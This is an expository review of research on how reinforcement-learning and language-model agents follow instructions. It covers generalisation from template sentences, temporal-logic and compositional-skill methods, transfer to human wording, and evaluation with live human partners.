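An agent can do well on new sentences without general rules if its training covers enough combinations. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) links success on new combinations in SCAN-like tasks to the entropy, or variety, of the training data. But covering enough combinations can take many examples. On most of gSCAN's tests, Qiu and colleagues' transformer did much worse when trained on fewer than about 144,000 examples, 40% of the full 360,000. Removing three words from the language cut the full training set to about 110,000 examples, and the transformer then needed more than 88,000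 of them (80%), which is fewer in total but still many for such a small vocabulary.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues counted how many demonstrations an imitating agent needed to reach 99% success in BabyAI, and how many episodes an agent needed if it learned from reward.

| Level | Task | Demonstrations | Episodes with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | Always go to the red ball | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
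| GoToLocal | Go to the named object | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| PutNextLocal | Put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |

BabyAI's grammar allows at most 56 instructions in GoToLocal, so the agent needed at least 16,000 episodes per instruction, enough to learn each one separately. It probably didn't learn them entirely separately, though, because GoToLocal has up to 18 kinds of target but took only three or four times as many episodes as GoToRedBall, which has one. The agent may have reused its ability to move around a room, rather than the meaning of "red", from one target to the next.

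Earlier practice helped when it involved choosing between objects. After training on GoToLocal, which required such choices, an agent learning by imitation needed 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn to pick up objects described by colour, shape and location, compared with 204,000 to 241,000 without that practice. Practice in a maze with only one object, where the agent could ignore the instruction, didn't help it learn to find named objects in a maze and may have made that harder. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that training with a human teacher would become realistic only if data needs fell at least a thousandfold.

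BabyAI agents needed many training episodes partly for reasons unrelated to language. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three small changes to the agent. It removed an early step that merged information from neighbouring cells, added connections that let information bypass some layers, and gave the network learned codes for object types and colours. None of these changed the part of the network that processes the sentence. The first two changes alone reduced the episodes needed for GoToLocal from 1.31 million to 437,000, and for PutNextLocal from 2.98 million to 1.01 million.

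With all three changes, success on BossLevel, the hardest level, rose from 77% to 90.4%. Those agents learned by imitating a million demonstrations, not from reward, and Hui and colleagues report a single training run. The rise suggests that many of the earlier failures came from how the agent perceived the grid or combined what it perceived with the instruction. It doesn't show that the agents recombine words better, because BossLevel doesn't deliberately withhold any combination of words from training.

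### Translating instructions into logic

Another approach is to supply the structure directly, as Tuli and colleagues did when they translated the cooking games' instructions into a formal logic. They used linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬). F p means that p is true at some point, G p that p is always true, X p that p is true at the next step, and p U q that p stays true until q is. For the recipe with the chopped and fried red potato, the formula is:

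F(taken) ∧ F(chopped) ∧ F(fried) ∧ F(prepared) ∧ F(eaten)

"Taken", "chopped" and "fried" refer to the potato, the other two to the meal. After every action, a program updates the formula so that it contains only what remains to be done. F p becomes "true" and drops out once p is true, and otherwise stays as it is:

1. The agent picks up the potato, which leaves F(chopped) ∧ F(fried) ∧ F(prepared) ∧ F(eaten).
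2. It chops the potato, which leaves F(fried) ∧ F(prepared) ∧ F(eaten).
3. It fries the potato and prepares the meal, which leaves F(eaten).
4. It eats the meal. The whole formula is now true, and the agent earns a bonus of 1 on top of the game's own points.

The formula doesn't fix the order of the steps. To require chopping before frying, it would need a part such as ¬fried U chopped, which becomes false as soon as the agent fries an unchopped potato. When a formula becomes false, the agent loses 1 point and the episode ends. Tuli and colleagues used this rule to make the agent read the recipe. The first instruction was X(cookbook examined), so any other first move in the kitchen ended the game.

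The designers supplied most of the composition here. A hand-written program translated the game's messages into formulas, and existing software updated them. The agent learned which actions would make a fact such as "fried" true. When Tuli and colleagues stopped updating the formula, the agent performed worse than agents without any logic. It also did much better after training on 100 games instead of 20, which they attribute to its seeing more of the facts that formulas can mention. The logic made steps easy to recombine, but the agent still learned each step by encountering it in training.

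An agent of this kind depends on its translator. Tuli and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could replace the hand-written program after seeing six examples. The largest version translated 93.2% of 234 messages exactly and another 5.6% correctly except for brackets or spaces. The smallest version translated none correctly, and its output included made-up facts such as "banana_pork_chop_in_player". An agent could never complete a formula that contained such a fact.

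Other errors are harder to notice because the agent can satisfy the wrong formula. *RESTL* (2025) reports that a language model trained to translate English into a related logic used F ("eventually") for "remains". If an instruction to remain in the green zone were translated as F(green), a robot could enter the zone, leave at once and count as successful. The mistake would not lower the agent's reward, since the reward comes from the same formula.

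Recombination is also a problem for systems that translate natural language into temporal logic. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) criticises one of them, Lang2LTL, for relying on specific patterns and handling new formulas poorly. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) instead break the translation into questions with a fixed set of answers. They report that this works for facts and time patterns that were new to the system.

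Newer agents learn more of the composition themselves. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) converts each formula into a series of subgoals written with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose there are four facts, a, b, c and d, and a subgoal is met when the true facts are exactly one of these sets: a alone; a and b; a and d; or a, b and d. An earlier agent, DeepLTL, receives that list. The new agent, StructLTL, receives the equivalent "a and not c". It has a learned vector for each fact, and it learns through reward how to combine those vectors for "and" and "or".

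Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents in a simulated warehouse on subgoals that joined at most two facts with "and", then tested them on subgoals that joined three. Across six test tasks, StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of episodes and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%. StructLTL had learned something about "and" that extended beyond its training, but it had considerable help. Its network adds up the vectors of the joined facts, so the design already accommodates a third, and the simulator supplies the information about which facts are true.

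Dividing a task into parts can also fail when the parts affect each other. GenZ-LTL, the agent in *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), focuses on the current subgoal. Jackermeier and colleagues tested it in a world where entering a purple zone makes every green zone disappear. On three tasks that required planning ahead, it succeeded in 49% to 65% of episodes, while StructLTL, which takes later subgoals into account, succeeded in 92% to 94%. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) reports success on complex formulas where existing methods fail.

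### Combining learned skills

Designers can also make the skills themselves combinable. A value function estimates how much reward an agent will earn from a given situation and action. Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies*, used a version that keeps a separate estimate for each object the agent could pick up. The agent earns 2 for a correct object and −0.1 otherwise. If we ignore the cost of walking, the functions for "red" and "ball" combine as follows:

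| Object | Red | Ball | Red and ball (minimum) | Red or ball (maximum) | Not red (1.9 − red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Red key | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Blue ball | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue key | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 |

The agent goes to the object with the highest value, so taking the minimum of the values for "red" and "ball" sends it to the red ball without further training. The number 1.9 is the sum of the highest and lowest values.

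Cohen and colleagues trained value functions for three shapes and six colours in BabyAI. A small language model, T5, then learned through reward to translate instructions like "pick up the red ball" into expressions like "pickup_red and pickup_ball". The system was trained on the 18 tasks one at a time in random order, and the only logical operator they used was "and". After learning one task, the system needed 86% fewer training steps for the second.

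That figure covers only the translator's training, because the value functions were already in place. It also depended on T5's earlier training on ordinary text. An untrained copy of T5 with the same value functions needed only 6% fewer steps for the second task. The function names may also have helped the pretrained model, since "pickup_red" contains the word "red" and the translator could succeed largely by copying.

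Cohen and colleagues noticed that the translator could also take a shortcut by using colour alone or shape alone, so they made the penalty for failure twice as large as the reward for success. Their test for having learned a task would not reliably catch this shortcut. In the version with one wrong object, chosen at random from 18 kinds, translating "pick up the red ball" as "pickup_red" fails only if the agent picks up a red key or a red box. The wrong object is one of these in one episode in nine, and the agent then picks it about half the time, so colour alone succeeds in about 94% of episodes. A task counted as learned after 95 successes in 100 episodes, which a translator using colour alone would manage about half the time.

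The successor, CERLLA, removes the clue in the names by giving the nine value functions arbitrary ones, Symbol_0 to Symbol_8 (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025, *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*). For each instruction, GPT-4 proposes ten expressions and the agent tries each one in 100 episodes. If an expression succeeds at least 92% of the time, the system stores it with its instruction. The system includes up to ten of these stored pairs in GPT-4's prompt for later instructions, and GPT-4's weights never change.

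The tasks use "and", "or" and "not". Each of the 18 pairs of a colour and a shape gives eight tasks, such as "pick up a box that is not yellow", and each of the nine single attributes gives two more, making 162 in total. CERLLA reached 92% success, matching a version that received the correct expressions. A standard BabyAI agent without built-in composition reached about 80% after 21 million steps. CERLLA needed only 600,000 steps with instructions, but it had already used 19 million to learn its value functions. When Cohen and colleagues withheld a random half of the tasks, CERLLA did about equally well on both halves, while the standard agent did worse on the withheld ones.

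CERLLA learned word meanings from reward, because only trial and error could reveal which symbol stood for "red". It didn't learn how to combine them, because GPT-4 already knew how English uses "or" and "not", and the designers supplied the arithmetic. The designers also supplied the concept of red. The agent practised picking up each of the 18 kinds of object for a million steps, and a rule then built the "red" function by giving high values to the red ones. A new kind of object would have required more training, even if its colour and shape were familiar.

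The agent's success also depends on the parser. An expression that breaks the rules of the notation makes the episode fail, while one that is valid but wrong leads the agent to competently pick up the wrong object. With the older GPT-3.5 as its parser, CERLLA eventually found a rewarded expression for most tasks, but its success rate was no better than the standard agent's. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to stored expressions that were inconsistent or needlessly complicated. For example, for "pick up a grey object or not a ball", CERLLA had stored the equivalent of "a grey ball, or not a ball", which describes the right objects but is a poor example for translating other sentences.

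Reward can also favour an expression that omits part of the instruction. For "pick up a yellow object or not a box", the expression "not a box" fails only if all five objects in the room are boxes. One of the five always fits the instruction, so it would have to be a yellow box, and the four random objects would have to be boxes too. If all fitting objects are equally likely, this happens about once in a thousand episodes. The same kind of omission works for all 54 of the 162 tasks that join two attributes with "or" and negate at least one. When CERLLA finds two successful expressions for the same instruction, it keeps the shorter one, so it would keep "not a box" instead of the correct translation. A room with one yellow box and four boxes of other colours would expose the error.

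## Does training on template sentences carry over to the way people write?

In most of the tests so far, the program that wrote the training instructions also wrote the test instructions. People choose other words, make typing mistakes and sometimes misname what they see. A year after the experiments with "not", Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, tested whether agents trained only on template sentences could cope with human instructions. Their method, SHIFTT (Simulation-to-Human Instruction Following via Transfer from Text), works as follows:

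1. Take a language model that has already learned from ordinary text. They used BERT, which gives each word or part of a word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence.
2. Train an agent by reinforcement learning on template instructions, with BERT as its language encoder.
3. Give the agent instructions that people have typed, without any further training.

### Collecting human instructions

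In the finding task, a simulated room contains two objects and the instruction is "Find a" followed by a name. The agent has to lift the named object more than a metre and hold it there for five steps. An agent that guesses which object is meant succeeds half the time. There are 80 names, and each applies to at least 12 different 3D models.

In the putting task, the room contains a bed, a tray and three movable objects, and a typical instruction is "Put a mug on the tray". An agent that picks an object at random and puts it on either the bed or the tray at random succeeds one time in six (0.17). To learn the task, agents also had to practise easier ones, such as lifting the named object or putting it near the tray. Training took 30 million episodes.

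For the finding task, 40 crowd workers each walked around rooms containing a single object and typed what they saw. For the putting task, workers saw one movable object, coloured red, and either the bed or the tray, coloured white. They had to imagine asking somebody to put the red object on the white one, without mentioning the colours. They never saw the template sentence for the scene, so they had to name both objects themselves. But they saw three examples, including "Put the ball on the plate", which probably encouraged short commands built much like the template. The test therefore covers new vocabulary and spelling better than new grammar.

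The putting templates use 19 different words: "put", "a", "on", "the", "bed", "tray" and the names of 13 movable objects. (The paper's text mentions ten such objects, but its list has 13, which fits the word count.) The human instructions use 180 different words. Some contain typing errors, such as "Keep the cup in atub", and one worker apparently mistook a train for a tractor. In the finding task, the vocabulary grew from 82 words in the templates to 557 in the human instructions.

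### What the encoder contributed

Hill and colleagues compared agents that differed mainly in how they encoded instructions. The simplest learned a vector for each whole word from scratch. Others split words into smaller units, so that a misspelt or unusual word might still contain familiar parts. Some also trained with typing noise, in which each character had a 1% chance of being replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard, so about 18% of 20-character sentences would contain an error. The BERT agents either averaged BERT's vectors or passed them through an extra attention layer that combined words with parts of the image.

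The table gives success rates on the putting task. R is again the share of above-chance performance that an agent keeps, here when it moves from template instructions to human ones.

| Encoder | Template | Synonym for the object | Synonym for the destination | Both synonyms | Human instruction | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, from scratch | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
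| Sub-words and typing noise, from scratch | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| BERT's word vectors without context | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| BERT and attention | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| BERT, attention and typing noise | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Human players | – | – | – | – | 0.69 | – |

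All the agents were nearly perfect on templates, so their training scores didn't predict how well they would follow human instructions. The best BERT agent scored 0.98 on templates and 0.70 on human instructions, with chance at 0.17, so it retained 65% of its above-chance performance. The agent that learned whole words from scratch retained 23%.

Pretraining doesn't explain all of that difference. An agent with sub-words and typing noise that had seen no text except templates retained 49%, more than any BERT agent without typing noise. Adding typing noise to the BERT agent with attention raised its score on human instructions from 0.43 to 0.70. Human instructions also often include words from the templates. For instance, "Move the train toy onto the bed" names both objects as the template does, so an agent needs little knowledge of English to follow it.

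The synonym tests remove this overlap. When both nouns were new, the best BERT agent scored 0.70, while the agent with sub-words and noise scored 0.13. (Scores can fall below 0.17 because that figure assumes the agent always puts something on the bed or the tray.) Reward on templates could teach an agent what a mug looks like and how to carry it, but not what "cup" means. So most of the transfer to new words came from text pretraining. The tolerance for typing errors that agents learned in the simulator also mattered a great deal for human instructions as a whole.

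Hill and colleagues interpret the synonym scores as a difference between words and phrases. BERT's vectors without context helped somewhat with single synonyms, but only the full model did well when both nouns changed. However, the best agent's result can be explained without any special grasp of whole phrases. It scored 0.88 with a new word for the object, 0.79 with a new word for the destination, and 0.70 with both. The last score matches the product of the first two, as expected if the two kinds of error were independent.

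Pretraining mattered less for human wording in the finding task. The best BERT agent scored 0.76 and the best agent trained from scratch scored 0.70, which gives R values of 0.60 and 0.56. The gap was wider with synonyms, at 0.77 against 0.64.

Even those synonym scores may overstate how well agents without pretraining understood unfamiliar words, because 22 of the 80 synonyms had been used in training as names for other objects. For example, "Find a pencil" became "Find a pen", and the agent had already learned to find pens, so it could succeed by choosing whichever object looked more like a pen. An agent that matched its training performance on those 22 synonyms and guessed on the other 58 would score about 0.61. The agent that learned whole words without typing noise scored 0.58, so it may not have understood any unfamiliar words.

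### Why the encoder stayed frozen

Hill and colleagues kept BERT's weights fixed during training because they expected the many small updates of reinforcement learning to make it overfit to the templates. BERT starts with similar vectors for "mug" and "cup", but training on templates rewards any change that helps with "mug", even if it moves the two vectors apart.

Hill and colleagues don't report a comparison with an unfrozen BERT, but the attention layer, which did learn during training, gives some indirect evidence. Without typing noise, agents that used this layer to combine words with the image did worse on human instructions than agents that averaged BERT's vectors. Noise also improved most of the synonym scores, although the synonyms contained no typing errors. Hill and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the layer from fitting the exact template sentences too closely.

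The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks. Only five people took part, in a test of 20 episodes, and their failures were partly due to ambiguous instructions, similar-looking objects and awkward controls. People and agents can reach the same average by failing on different instructions, so the result doesn't establish Hill and colleagues' inference that the best agents must have been nearly perfect whenever they had a reasonable chance. The best agent also failed 30% of the time when both nouns were correctly spelled synonyms. Most of those synonyms were ordinary, such as "automobile" for a car, though some were misleading, such as "airplane" for a helicopter when the set also included a plane.

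### Frozen encoders in a larger world

*CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) tested frozen encoders on a much wider range of instructions. Its agents play Craftax, a survival game where they collect materials, make tools and build structures. GPT-4 wrote five or six wordings for each goal, so the language is far more varied than template sentences, though no person wrote it. Three of the four agents used a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The fourth, Dynalang, learns to predict future text and images.

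| Agent | Training instructions | New wordings | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT vector added to image features | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Same, with a plan written by GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| DistilBERT vector adjusts image processing | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Dynalang | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On average, the DistilBERT agents' performance fell less with new wordings than with new combinations of familiar objects and tasks. Training with several wordings per goal may have helped, since an agent that sees only one is never trained to treat two sentences as equivalent. Success still varied widely between wordings of the same goal. An agent succeeded 85% of the time when told to "Make a line of 2 blocks using table", 46% when told to "Construct a row of 2 pieces with the crafting station", and 33% when the instruction mentioned a "crafting platform".

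It's hard to say how much of this performance depends on language. Volovikova and colleagues didn't test a blind agent, so R has no meaningful value here. The agents also earned small rewards for making progress in the game, whatever the instruction was.

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, scores agents more strictly, failing any attempt in which the agent achieves something in the game that the instruction didn't ask for. A language model first turns each instruction into a plan, using a standard vocabulary of subtasks, and the agent sees only one step of the plan at a time. This agent scored 0.21 on training instructions with several goals and 0.20 on new wordings of them, while agents without such plans reached only 0.08 on the training instructions. The language model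 removes most of the variation in wording before the instruction reaches the part of the system that learned from reward. But the low scores show that understanding the wording was only a small part of the difficulty.

Researchers can also train agents without templates. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write instructions that matched what a Craftax agent had done. An attempt that failed at its original instruction could then count as a success at another. The agent earned its reward when the vector for an instruction was similar enough to the vector for what had happened. With this method, researchers don't have to write a checker for every sentence, but the method may reward near misses, the problem that Huang and colleagues found in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

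### When the whole language model learns from reward

Many current agents are language models whose weights change during reinforcement fine-tuning, so they lack the protection of a frozen encoder. ALFWorld, the text-based household, is useful for testing them because its goals come from 12 templates, such as "put a clean {item} in {recep}", where {recep} is a container or surface.

Earlier agents for this household learned mainly by imitation and did worse when people wrote the goals. In the original paper, *ALFWorld* (2020), an agent trained in the text version achieved 19% of template goals in familiar simulated rooms but only 8% of human-written goals. Micheli and Fleuret got much better results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (2021) by training GPT-2 on 3,553 demonstrations. Their agent achieved 95% of template goals in unfamiliar rooms and 57% of human-written goals.

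They also trained a version on just 42 demonstrations and then let it practise, using its successful attempts as further training examples. In unfamiliar rooms, practice raised its success rate from 40% to 60% on template goals and from 22% to 37% on human-written goals. Rewarding a model for reaching template goals can therefore help it reach human-written goals when it can already interpret some human wording and mainly lacks skill at the task.

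*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that this help has limits. The researchers used a language model to reword 226 ALFWorld goals in 29 ways, producing 6,554 instructions. People checked a sample of 328, and after discussion the researchers judged that 97.3% had kept their meaning. The table shows success rates on reworded instructions that kept the original object words and on those that used synonyms. The last column adds BINDIntent, a program that replaces synonyms with names from the environment.

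| Model | Original object words | Synonyms | Synonyms with BINDIntent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement | 22.5% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after StraTA training | 89.6% | 15.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GiGPO training | 89.2% | 12.1% | 57.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3-24B, prompted only | 76.5% | 44.2% | 56.5% |

StraTA, a method of reinforcement fine-tuning, raised success by 67 points with the original object words but by only 11 with synonyms. The larger Mistral model, with no training in ALFWorld, succeeded less often with the original words but about three times as often with synonyms.

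Training on templates seems to have left the models' ability to recognize synonyms almost unchanged. When Kim and colleagues gave the models a full list of object names and asked which one a synonym referred to, the 7B models answered nearly 80% correctly, and reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Yet when the trained agents saw the object they needed, they took it over 90% of the time if the instruction used its original name, and only 20% to 56% of the time if it used a synonym. Robot policies may have a similar problem. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when rewording an instruction makes them fail, their actions still contain traces of the right task.

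Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent's limited view. If an agent looking for a "novel" sees a "book", an unopened drawer might still contain an object called "novel". The templates also offer a shortcut. During training, an object always has the same name in the goal as in the household, so an agent can succeed by matching text. The agents in Hill and colleagues' 3D room couldn't rely on matching text, because they had to connect a word to an image.

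BINDIntent deals with the drawer problem in four steps:

1. It compares the word in the instruction with the names of all objects seen so far, using word vectors from a separate source, and picks the closest.
2. It estimates p, the probability that a new object's name would be a worse match than the current best.
3. If k places remain unexplored, it treats each as one chance of finding a better match. The probability that the current best survives is P = pᵏ.
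4. As P rises, the program becomes more likely to replace the word in the instruction with the object's name.

If p is 0.9, for example, P is 0.35 with ten unopened drawers but 0.81 with two. Replacing the word immediately, without allowing for unseen objects, raised the GiGPO agent's success with synonyms to 41.9% but cut its success with the original words from 89.2% to 62.5%. BINDIntent raised success with synonyms further and left success with the original words almost unchanged. BINDIntent didn't change the agent itself, so the agent must already have had the skills for many of the tasks it had failed.

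### Training on more than one wording

A more direct remedy is to vary the wording during training. The clearest controlled test used robot policies trained by imitation. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA, a policy that had learned each LIBERO task with a single instruction. On the Spatial suite, replacing that instruction with a paraphrase cut success from 85.6% to 47.6%. They then trained the policy further on the same demonstrations, with either paraphrased or original instructions. After training on paraphrases, a new wording no longer reduced success, while the policy trained on the original instructions still lost 32 percentage points. The benefit extended to phrasings kept out of training.

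A policy could also become unaffected by rewording because it ignores its instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that changes in language had little effect on several robot policies, and further tests showed that these policies tended to ignore language completely. To check for this, Li and colleagues also gave policies the instruction for a different task in the same scene. Paraphrases reduced success only where the policy needed the right instruction to succeed, and training on paraphrases didn't make the policy rely less on its instructions.

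The size of the loss also depends on which words change. A stronger policy, OpenVLA-OFT, lost 10.4 points on LIBERO's Goal suite with Li and colleagues' paraphrases, which kept every reference to an object clear. It lost about 33 points on the same suite with an earlier set of paraphrases, which often changed the object words. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) likewise warns that a single score for language robustness would depend on how the test's designers reworded the instructions.

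Automatically written paraphrases can also change the task by mistake. A member of Li and colleagues' team checked 240 of the team's paraphrases by hand and judged that 78 changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. When the researchers left those paraphrases out, the estimated losses stayed within their original margins of error.

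## Can such agents work with people in live interaction?

People in a live session react to what the agent does, unlike a fixed collection of human sentences. They simplify an instruction that has just failed, make up names for things, or say "the other one" and expect the agent to remember the first. An agent that works with people has to follow the conversation and adjust to its partner as well as cope with unfamiliar wording.

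### Learning one player's language

The block game SHRDLURN tests how quickly a system can adjust to one person. The player sees piles of coloured blocks and uses any language, including an invented one, to ask the system to change them. After each attempt, the player shows the system the correct result. Sessions often last only a few dozen instructions, so the system has to learn from few examples.

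In *The Fast and the Flexible*, Leonandya, Hupkes and colleagues (2018) tested whether training on an artificial language would prepare a neural network to work with real players. Every instruction in the language follows one pattern, as in "remove red at 3rd tile", and two verbs, four colours and 11 positions give 88 instructions. The network trained on 42,000 examples, each pairing an instruction and a set of piles with the correct result. Training was supervised, with no reinforcement learning and no pretraining on ordinary text. The best network scored 100% on instructions and piles kept out of training.

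The network kept learning during each session, training briefly after every instruction on the results the player had shown so far. Seven copies learned in parallel, each starting with different vectors for the new words, and the copy that did best on earlier examples made the next prediction.

Leonandya and colleagues first simulated a player who replaced known words with new ones, as in "rmv braun at evr tile". When the player replaced all the verbs, colours and positions, the network got 73.3% of 45 instructions right, with its early mistakes counted. A network with no earlier training got 36.7% right.

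A high score didn't always mean the network had learned the new words correctly. In a session with three replaced words, it got about 80% right, but its vector for "rmv" had become more similar to the vector for "brown" than its vector for "braun" had. Half of its errors came from the one instruction that contained all three new words.

Leonandya and colleagues used recordings of 97 sessions for the test with real players, although their table of results gives the number as 220. The table shows average accuracy over a session.

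| Preparation before the session | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Artificial language, keeping only the part of the network that rearranges blocks | 23.0% |
| Artificial language, keeping the whole network | 22.6% |
| Scrambled artificial language, keeping only the part that rearranges blocks | 20.7% |
| Hand-coded operations for the game | 33% |

Keeping the part of the network that had learned the artificial language gave no advantage. Scrambling the language's words and word order removed any resemblance to English, but the network kept about three-quarters of the benefit of practice (7.2 of 9.5 points). It had mostly learned what kinds of change players ask for, and very little about how they word their requests.

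The players in these recordings had worked with the hand-coded system, so any adjustments they made suited that system and not the network. Some also used language in ways the grammar didn't cover. One player wrote "remove the orange block from the brown block", using a block to identify a place. The network struggled with such sentences.

### Learning from recorded play

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) replaced template instructions with recordings of pairs of people working together in a simulated playroom. The setter received a general prompt, such as asking the other player to lift something, and turned it into a specific instruction or question. The solver then responded. The 610,608 recorded episodes contained 320,144 different utterances by setters.

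The researchers started with imitation because, if an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch about 1,000 attempts before seeing anything to reward. Their agent learned mainly by copying human solvers. It also learned by reinforcement, with rewards from a second network that classified behaviour as the agent's or a person's. The agent received more reward when it behaved like a human solver, but no program checked whether it had followed its instruction.

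The researchers compared several versions of the agent, and human judges scored videos of them responding to recorded instructions and questions.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation, without language input | under 5% |
| Imitation | 20.1% |
| Imitation and side tasks linking words to images | 37.3% |
| The same, with reward for human-like behaviour | 46.8% |
| The same, with practice on replayed human instructions | 57.0% |
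| Human solvers | over 90% |

The first two rows show that these tasks required language, since both agents learned by imitation alone and only one received instructions. Of the last two agents, one practised on instructions that another copy of the agent had made up, while the other followed a human setter's recorded instructions in half of its practice episodes. When people gave the best agent instructions live, it succeeded 59.0% of the time.

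Imitation could also produce a shortcut. In a smaller experiment, every synthetic instruction told the agent to put some object on the bed. An agent trained only by imitation seemed to pick up objects at random and take them to the bed, so it had learned the routine without learning which object the noun referred to. Adding either the side tasks or the reward improved its performance.

The researchers also removed every orange duck from one agent's training, but kept ducks of other colours and other orange objects. When told to lift an orange duck, that agent did almost as well as one that had trained with orange ducks. The test rooms contained ducks of other colours, so the agent needed the word "orange" to choose the right one. But it could have ignored "duck" unless something else in the room was also orange.

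In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Interactive Agents Team, 2021), DeepMind dropped reinforcement learning. The new agent, MIA, learned by imitating almost three years of recorded play in a house with several rooms. It also trained on one other task, judging whether an image and an instruction belonged together. MIA succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people who weren't trying to make it fail. The rise from 59% in 2020 doesn't measure how much the agent improved, because the setting had changed.

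People also use words that an agent has never encountered. Yan, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, tested how little language an agent needs to learn a new word. They trained a network to describe images from the simulated house, using as few as 150 captions that mentioned drums. That network then supplied captions while an agent learned by imitation from tasks that never involved a drum. Afterwards, the agent could lift a drum and bring it to someone on request. It had learned the word separately from the skill, as systematic generalisation requires. However, this happened during training, so a person couldn't have taught it "drum" partway through a conversation.

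### Learning from human judgments

Once an agent succeeds fairly often, human judgments become more informative. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022), DeepMind's researchers turned such judgments into a reward:

1. People gave instructions to an agent that had learned by imitation. Others watched the recordings and marked moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. The researchers collected 5.1 million marks, including some on recordings of human solvers.
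2. A network learned to give each moment x of an episode a score, U(x), based on everything up to that point. It learned to raise the score after a mark for progress and lower it after a mark for a mistake.
3. To make the network pay attention to language, the researchers created false examples in about a third of cases. They swapped in an instruction or a reply from another episode, so that the behaviour no longer fitted the words.
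4. The agent then practised, and its reward at each step was the change in score, U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ).

Suppose the score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the agent picks up the right toy and falls back to 0.2 when it drops the toy. The agent earns 0.4 and then loses it, so it gains almost nothing by repeating the two actions. The marks also discourage some near misses. When a person asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward fell as the agent picked up a red fruit.

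The agent started from a network trained by imitation and continued to imitate people while it learned from reward. It had no pretraining on ordinary text. In live sessions it succeeded 89% of the time, which the paper reports as 93% of the human success rate in one place and 92% in another. Adding reinforcement learning made the agent significantly better than one trained only by imitation, with a larger improvement on physical tasks than on answering questions.

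Another version of the agent is more relevant to synthetic language because it was trained on six kinds of template task, such as "Put object X next to Y", where X and Y stand for objects in the house. It did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 difficult situations taken from human sessions. The researchers suggest that it couldn't generalise to the variety of human requests. But this agent also practised fewer kinds of task and received its rewards from a program, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from the synthetic language.

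### Why scripted tests predict live scores poorly

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) compares several ways of testing agents. It treats live sessions as the standard and scores each cheaper test by how closely it reproduces the live ranking of the agents. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Cheaper test | Correlation with live ranking |
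|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts recorded human actions | 0.46 |
| Template tasks scored by a program | 0.64 |
| Recorded human situations, with the agent's response judged by people | 0.81 |

The template tasks were useful for identifying very poor agents but less useful for comparing good ones. They covered only a small part of what people ask for, and their definitions of success were somewhat arbitrary. A programmer has to decide, for example, how high an object must be raised to count as lifted. An agent that couldn't speak could also do well on a movement task, but it would be seriously handicapped when interacting with a person.

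For the third test, the researchers replayed a recorded session up to a chosen moment, then let the agent take over. One instruction was to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. In a failed attempt, the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion with it. It had responded to "touch" and "yellow candle" but not to how the words were combined. A score based on whether the agent approached a named object would not have revealed this mistake.

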